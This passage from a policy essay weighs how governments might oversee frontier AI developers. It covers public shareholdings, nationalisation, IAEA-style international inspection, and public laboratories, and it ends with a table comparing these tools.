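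The US government already has this problem in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the government acquired these stakes during Trump's second term without approval from Congress. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the spending at around $30 billion and reports that the legal authority for many of the deals is untested.

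Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a public wealth fund hold the shares and that the ministry that regulates or buys AI have no part in managing them. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended, and it would avoid board seats or give them to independent people with a purely financial task. Safety rules would come from general laws, not from shareholder pressure.

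This would make the regulator more independent, but it would also remove the control that made the shares useful for safety. A passive stake might even increase the companies' influence over the government. Kalash suggests that a company could see a 5 per cent stake as political insurance that is cheaper than an antitrust case or strict regulation. A state that mainly wants safer models would do better to pass the safety law than to buy shares.

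### For and against government control

Adam Thierer's essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both full nationalisation and partial government stakes. Thierer argues that competition among many firms shows which ideas work, whereas officials would choose winners and protect them. In his view, companies would focus on pleasing politicians, and the United States would lose the openness that put its technology industry ahead. He also worries about freedom of speech, because a government with influence over the companies could press them to change their models' answers. He compares this to the conduct of the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who he says has threatened broadcasters over their coverage.

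The U.S. Steel plant supports part of this case, since the government used its golden share to save jobs, a purpose unrelated to most safety concerns. Thierer's historical evidence fits his conclusion less well. He describes how the Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from competition until Congress abolished it, but the board regulated private airlines and did not own them, so officials can evidently become too close to an industry without holding shares in it. Thierer also accepts generally applicable regulation, which makes his essay a much weaker argument against a law requiring safety tests than against public ownership. His argument also relies on entrepreneurs being free to fail and try again, which works badly for mistakes that can't be undone.

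The case for full nationalisation is that partial ownership leaves the government negotiating with investors who want a return. As sole owner, the government could stop a training run or restrict how all the staff used a model internally. The Fable 5 order did not forbid training, and inside Anthropic it restricted only foreign nationals. Nationalisation would also give the government existing teams and data centres, so it would not have to start years behind. If it took over all the leading companies, they would no longer have to race each other, and the public would receive all the profits.

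The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. If a half share in the companies covered by Sanders's bill is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spends in a year. A president also could not order the takeover alone. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Even a lawful purchase would not oblige the researchers to stay.

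*National Security Case for AI* (2024), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, argues that the government should own and run some cloud computing, data and model development itself, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. This is less drastic than buying the whole industry and seems more practical, because the regulator could set rules for private developers while the public operation provided an alternative to them. The government would still need most of the legal powers it would need if it had no laboratory.

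### International limits and inspectors

A government's laws and shareholdings have little effect on developers in rival countries. Some advocates of international rules therefore want governments to agree on "red lines", such as abilities that no AI system may have, and then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. At a summit in India in 2026, Sam Altman joined Demis Hassabis in calling for such a body, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for red lines with enforcement. Companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to define which risks they would consider intolerable, but the promise was voluntary and each company set its own thresholds.

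The IAEA's inspectors work largely by accounting. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and the inspectors measure it, attach seals and install cameras. If any is missing, they investigate. An AI agency could count advanced chips in a similar way and compare a data centre's electricity use with the training runs the centre had declared. It could not account for finished models this way, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. The agency would have to inspect a dangerous model during training, or test it before anyone could use it.

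A government needs money, staff and chips to open a public laboratory, but it doesn't need its rivals' consent. The seven EFAI states can open theirs without asking the United States or China, whereas international inspectors could enter an American or Chinese data centre only with that country's permission. An inspection agreement would also need a measurable definition of a breach, a way to check for breaches without exposing commercial and military secrets, and a penalty that even a powerful country would take seriously.

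The IAEA's record shows how much inspectors depend on access and penalties. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which they discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then obtained broader rights to information and access, though only in countries that accepted them. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone, and the United States and China can each veto the Council's response.

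Even so, an inspection body could restrain several competing countries at once, which neither a European laboratory nor an American export order can do. It could also cost much less than a laboratory. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about 4% of what the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would need. A small country with no frontier developer could have a say in the limits. The main difficulty is that the two countries with the most to lose would have to be persuaded to sign.

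### What would a public project add?

The table compares the alternatives. The speeds and costs are rough judgements, since nobody has tried most of these methods on frontier AI.

| Method | What a government could stop or require | Speed | Public cost | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export order | Foreign access to a model on a company's servers; further promises in return for lifting the order | Hours | Very low | A state with authority over the developer |
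| EU market powers | Documents, tests, changes to a model or its withdrawal from sale | Probably months | A regulator's staff | Large markets |
| Audit law | Outside checks on a developer's practices | Slower than an order | Low | States where developers do business |
| Half of the shares | Decisions that need a majority of votes | Years to create, then as fast as the board acts | No purchase price, but probably long lawsuits | Mainly the developers' home state |
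| Passive 5 per cent stake | Almost nothing | Not applicable | None if the company gives the shares | States to which companies offer shares |
| International inspection | Development beyond agreed limits | Years to negotiate | Perhaps hundreds of millions a year | Treaty members |

If a government only wants to stop a model, a law is a better tool than a laboratory. A laboratory would take years to build, and the government would still need some other power over the companies. But the dispute over Fable 5 depended on a technical question, how dangerous the flaw was, and Washington reportedly relied on a demonstration by one of Anthropic's own investors. Independent experts could have tested the claim, and they wouldn't necessarily have needed a frontier laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release without building a frontier model itself.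 A laboratory's staff would have been more useful for judging whether Anthropic could fix the flaw quickly or had to retrain the model.

Middle powers have a stronger reason to build a public model, because their legal powers can remove a foreign model from their market but cannot supply a replacement. The value of a replacement depends on how many models they might lose and for how long. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout the suspension, so most customers could switch to those. An 18-day interruption to two models hardly justifies spending $500 billion on a project like Leicht's middle-power coalition. If the US government cut off every American model, or kept the best ones for itself for years, even a somewhat weaker public model would be far more valuable, provided the project had already secured its chips.

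A public project could also pay for research that helps the other methods work. Inspectors would need tools to check what a data centre is training, but companies have little commercial reason to develop tools whose main purpose is to catch them breaking a rule. University groups could do much of the early work with ordinary grants. A government laboratory could then provide the large cluster, and the permission to try to cheat on it, that researchers would need to test whether a method still works on a very large training run and whether a determined developer could fool it.
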